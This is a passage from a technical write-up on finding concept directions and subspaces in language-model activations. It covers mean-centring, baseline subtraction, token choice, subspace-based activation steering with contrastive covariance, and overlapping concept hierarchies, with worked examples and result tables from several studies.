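where μ_c is the mean activation vector over texts about concept c and μ₀ is the mean over comparison texts. It resembles a class direction, except that the user subtracts something first.

The term "concept subspace" often refers to a single subspace shared by all classes, rather than one fitted to each class. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) defines a concept as a variable with several values, such as speaker identity. All speakers then share one concept subspace, whereas CLAFIC would fit a separate subspace to each speaker. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) builds a shared subspace of at most ten dimensions from the mean activations of eleven languages. This subspace contains the directions in which the languages differ, but doesn't describe how texts within a language vary.

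### A mean shared by all activations

Activation vectors in language models usually lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) treats each vector as the sum of a component common to all words and one specific to its word. If the common component is large, it mostly determines every angle measured from the origin.

If three concepts have the mean vectors A = (20, 2, 0), B = (20, −1, 2) and C = (20, −1, −2), their overall mean is (20, 0, 0). Subtracting it from each vector leaves (0, 2, 0), (0, −1, 2) and (0, −1, −2).

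| | Before centring | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between A and B | 10.3° | 116.6° |
| Angle between B and C | 11.4° | 126.9° |
| Projection of A onto its own direction | 20.10 | 2.00 |
| Projection of A onto B's direction | 19.78 | −0.89 |

Before centring, a text about A scores 98 percent as high on B's direction as on A's. A threshold on the B score meant to detect texts about B would also accept texts about A.

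Choosing the best of the three classes is less of a problem. When all vectors share a long component and the classes differ at right angles to it, the angle between two vectors is roughly the distance between them divided by the length of that component, so the class direction at the smallest angle to a vector is nearly always that of the nearest class mean. This is one reason uncentred probes can work in image networks even though their activations share a large component.

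A class subspace with several dimensions loses more, because the shared mean accounts for the variance needed to meet the threshold. If each concept in the example has a total variance of 4 around its mean, a 99 percent threshold keeps only one component per class before centring and more than one afterwards.

Centring can also cause errors under the minimum-angle rule, which ignores sign. The vector (20, −1.5, 0.5) is closest to B and farthest from A. After centring, it is 162 degrees from A's direction and 45 degrees from B's, so a probe with signed directions chooses B. But it is only 18 degrees from the line through A's direction, so the minimum-angle rule with one component per class chooses A. Before centring, both rules choose B. Applying MASC to centred activations could therefore introduce errors that the shared mean had prevented.

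### What to subtract

In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) measured the effect of centring, using mathematical concepts such as rings and metric spaces. Another language model wrote up to 90 short texts for each concept. Gangloff averaged the last-token activation vectors of each concept's texts and compared five ways of turning these averages into concept directions. The table gives the results for 136 concepts in layer 16 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Separation is an AUROC, so 0.5 is chance. The last two columns show how texts about a specific concept score on a more general concept that includes it, and on an unrelated concept. Each score is relative to the score of the texts written for that general or unrelated concept.

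| What is subtracted or removed | Mean cosine between concepts | Separation | More general concept | Unrelated concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of non-mathematical texts | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Mean of general mathematical texts | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| The same, plus a "mathematics" direction | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Mean of general mathematical texts, plus ten principal components | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
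| Mean over all the concepts | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.76 | −0.03 |

Subtracting a baseline removes only what the concept texts have in common with the baseline. If the concept texts share a feature that the baseline lacks, such as being about mathematics, that feature remains in every concept direction. Subtracting the mean over all the concepts removes it by construction. Using this mean instead of the general mathematical baseline also improved separation on the three other models Gangloff tested, from 0.63–0.66 to 0.73–0.77.

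Removing principal components is a poor substitute for removing the mean, because the components describe how vectors vary around it. In the three language models examined by *Centered Ablation* (2026), the mean of one group of activations was between 77 and 84 degrees from the first centred component, so removing that component would leave the mean almost intact.

The same work found that ten of the mean vector's several thousand coordinates accounted for 13 percent of its squared length in Llama-3.1-8B, 35 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and 88 percent in Gemma-2-9B. In Gemma, the angle between two uncentred vectors may therefore depend mostly on ten coordinates. Centring removes the constant part of these coordinates, but if they also vary widely from text to text, they can still dominate the principal components. Dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation would prevent this, but it risks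 enlarging coordinates that contain mostly noise.

Variation around the mean can also be concentrated in a few directions. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that 30 principal components explained 40 to 90 percent of the variance in the activations of six language models, whose activation vectors have about 5,000 dimensions. The components came from all the activations together, not from each class separately.

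A large mean can also make an unstable method look stable. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) shows that cluster centres computed from uncentred activations have high cosine similarity with one another even when they represent different features. Two runs of a method may then seem to find the same directions only because the directions from both runs include the mean. The same applies to class directions, so a high cosine between two fits of the same class is good evidence of agreement only if the cosine between different classes is much lower.

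Still, centring doesn't improve every comparison. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) studied a language model's activations for 169 demographic groups, such as combinations of age and political party. The mean of the groups' vectors was 95 percent as long as the vectors were on average, so they pointed in nearly the same direction. Centring raised the correlation between the model's arrangement of the groups and survey data from 0.185 to 0.301 across all groups, but lowered it within each of the three types of group tested, for example from 0.455 to 0.375. The study kept the uncentred vectors because its analysis relied on comparisons within types.

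### Which token to read

A language model gives one activation vector per layer for every token, rather than one per layer for the whole input as an image network does, so the choice of token can change what the directions represent. Gangloff used the last token of the text, which can draw on everything before it. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* averaged activations over the tokens of the concept's name, because in early layers the model hasn't yet passed much information about a word to other positions. A probe at the last token could therefore miss a concept that an early layer represents elsewhere in the text.

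Averaging over all the tokens avoids choosing a token, but it mixes the concept with grammar, style and every other subject in the text. Examples per class are also harder to count. A text of 200 tokens gives 200 vectors, but they aren't independent examples because they come from one passage. Principal components fitted to them may describe the passage rather than the concept.

### One direction or several

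In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared single directions with subspaces for six concepts with many members: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. They recorded activations just before a word such as "lion" and fitted each method to some of the members. One method computes the centred principal components of all the concept's activation vectors and adds the concept's mean as an offset. This gives a flat surface through the class mean, as in CLAFIC-µ. Another method uses the main directions of the differences between individual members' means, with the same offset.

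To test a surface, the researchers drew random points s from it and replaced an activation vector h with (1 − α)h + αs while the model answered an unrelated prompt. Another language model judged whether the answers mentioned the concept, covered a variety of its members, read fluently and followed the prompt. The overall score runs from 0 to 2. These are the scores for days of the week:

| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
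|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mean-difference direction | 1.12 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Principal components with offset | 1.80 | 1.79 | 1.78 | 1.70 |
| Differences between members' means with offset | 1.81 | 1.76 | 1.81 | 1.71 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.86 | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

The subspaces scored much higher than the mean-difference direction, but mostly because of the offset. Across all six concepts on Gemma-3-1B, the mean-difference direction scored 1.04 and the subspaces with offsets scored 1.54 to 1.59. Points scattered in every direction around the concept's mean, with no subspace, scored 1.39. Increasing the number of dimensions from 1 to 16 changed the subspaces' scores only slightly. On the other three models, the scattered points did much worse, so the choice of directions mattered more.

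The single direction was also at a disadvantage because it had no offset. Its points lie on a line through the origin, so mixing them into an activation vector shrinks the mean that all activations share, which probably harms the text regardless of the concept. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a concept needs several dimensions, though it is stronger evidence that a surface should pass through the class mean.

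Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, used a subspace for each class to choose a better single direction. Their method starts by subtracting μ_G, the average of all the class means, from every activation vector. With δ_c = μ_c − μ_G and Σ_c for the covariance within class c, the average of xxᵀ over the centred vectors is

S_c = Σ_c + δ_cδ_cᵀ

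This is the matrix in Haralick's version of CLAFIC, which also moves the origin to the middle of the data. But instead of taking its eigenvectors, the method subtracts the average matrix of the other classes. For a target class t,

A_t = S_t − r × average of S_c over the other classes

The columns of W_t are the k leading eigenvectors of A_t, and the steering direction is the projection W_tW_tᵀδ_t. The projection removes parts of the mean difference that lie in directions where the other classes vary strongly.

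The constant r sets how heavily the method penalizes a direction for variation shared with other classes. Suppose the target class has average squared values of 90 and 8 on two axes, and the other classes have 80 and 2. With r = 1, the differences are 10 and 6, so the method selects the first axis even though it is prominent in every class. With r = 2, the differences are −70 and 4, so it selects the second. The Fukunaga–Koontz transform selects the second axis without such a constant because it compares shares instead of differences.

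Xenos and colleagues compared the method with others on three language models and four tasks. The results for Gemma-2-9B are typical. Scores range from 0 to 2 on AxBench, a benchmark of varied concepts, and from 0 to 100 on the other tasks.

| Method | Truthful answers | AxBench | Personality traits | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Mean difference from a reference class | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
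| Principal components of the target class | 85.7 | 0.53 | 72.7 | 77.5 |
| Contrastive covariance | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |
| Asking in the prompt | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |

The target class's own components did slightly better than the mean difference on two tasks and slightly worse on the other two. A class can vary strongly in directions that don't distinguish it from other classes, a weakness that also led engineers to modify CLAFIC. Contrastive covariance beat every other steering method in all 12 combinations of model and task. Its settings were tuned for each concept, but it still performed best in 10 of the 12 combinations with one fixed setting for all concepts.

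A controlled test suggests why. For each of ten concepts, the researchers took about 90 percent of the examples from a single topic. The centred mean difference then had a cosine of 0.85 with that topic's direction, and its AxBench score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Projection removed most of the topic without using topic labels, lowering the cosine to 0.07 and raising the score to 0.543.

*Beyond Language* (2026) gives more direct evidence on the number of dimensions. It computes a mean for each concept in five language models and applies principal component analysis to the means. In Llama-3.1-8B, the match between the vectors' similarities and the concepts rose from 0.265 with one dimension to 0.354 with five, but only to 0.374 with 17. Probes limited to ten dimensions were 8 to 20 percentage points more accurate than probes on the full vectors, probably because they had less irrelevant variation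 to fit. Several dimensions clearly worked better than one, but all the concepts share these dimensions, and a single shared dimension can only place the concepts along a line. The result therefore doesn't show how many dimensions each concept needs on its own.

The steering scores above don't measure how well the same subspaces would classify text, either. Gangloff inserted one sentence about a mathematical concept into unrelated texts. This raised the texts' score on the concept's direction by 0.15 standard deviations, and a language model acting as judge often noticed the difference. Steering along the direction raised the score by 0.21, but the judge noticed almost nothing. A direction can be good for detecting a concept but poor for making a model write about it, and the reverse may also be true.

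Some shared subspaces affect how a model handles a task. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) fitted a shared subspace to prompts that each demonstrated one of 34 relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. Swapping only the part of the activation inside that subspace shifted the model's predictions towards a different relation.

### Concepts that overlap

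Digits and types of clothing form separate classes, so choosing the closest class makes sense, but concepts in text often overlap. For example, every ring is also a group under addition, so a text about rings is to some extent about groups. In Gangloff's data, texts about a specific concept scored on average 76 percent as high on the next more general concept as texts about the general concept itself did. If a classifier had to pick one concept, one of two reasonable answers would count as an error. SIMCA tests each class separately, which suits such data better, although it requires a threshold for each concept.

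The centred directions also don't show which of two related concepts includes the other. They reflect how closely the concepts are related, but when Gangloff compared pairs equally far apart in the hierarchy, the scores did not distinguish a more general concept from an unrelated one.

Word counts are a useful control for language models, as raw pixels and random weights are for image networks. Gangloff built concept directions from counts of words and word pairs in the same texts, without using the language model's activations. These directions reflected how close the concepts were at least as well as the activations did. After Gangloff removed what word counts could explain, the activations no longer reflected this closeness. Concept directions can therefore look meaningful because texts on related subjects use similar words.

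The model represented more than these directions captured. A probe on its activations could predict whether a given object was an example of a given structure, while the same probe on word counts failed. Gangloff also recovered this relation with mean differences by asking questions about particular objects, reading the activation at the token that names the object, and subtracting the mean for objects that aren't examples of the structure.
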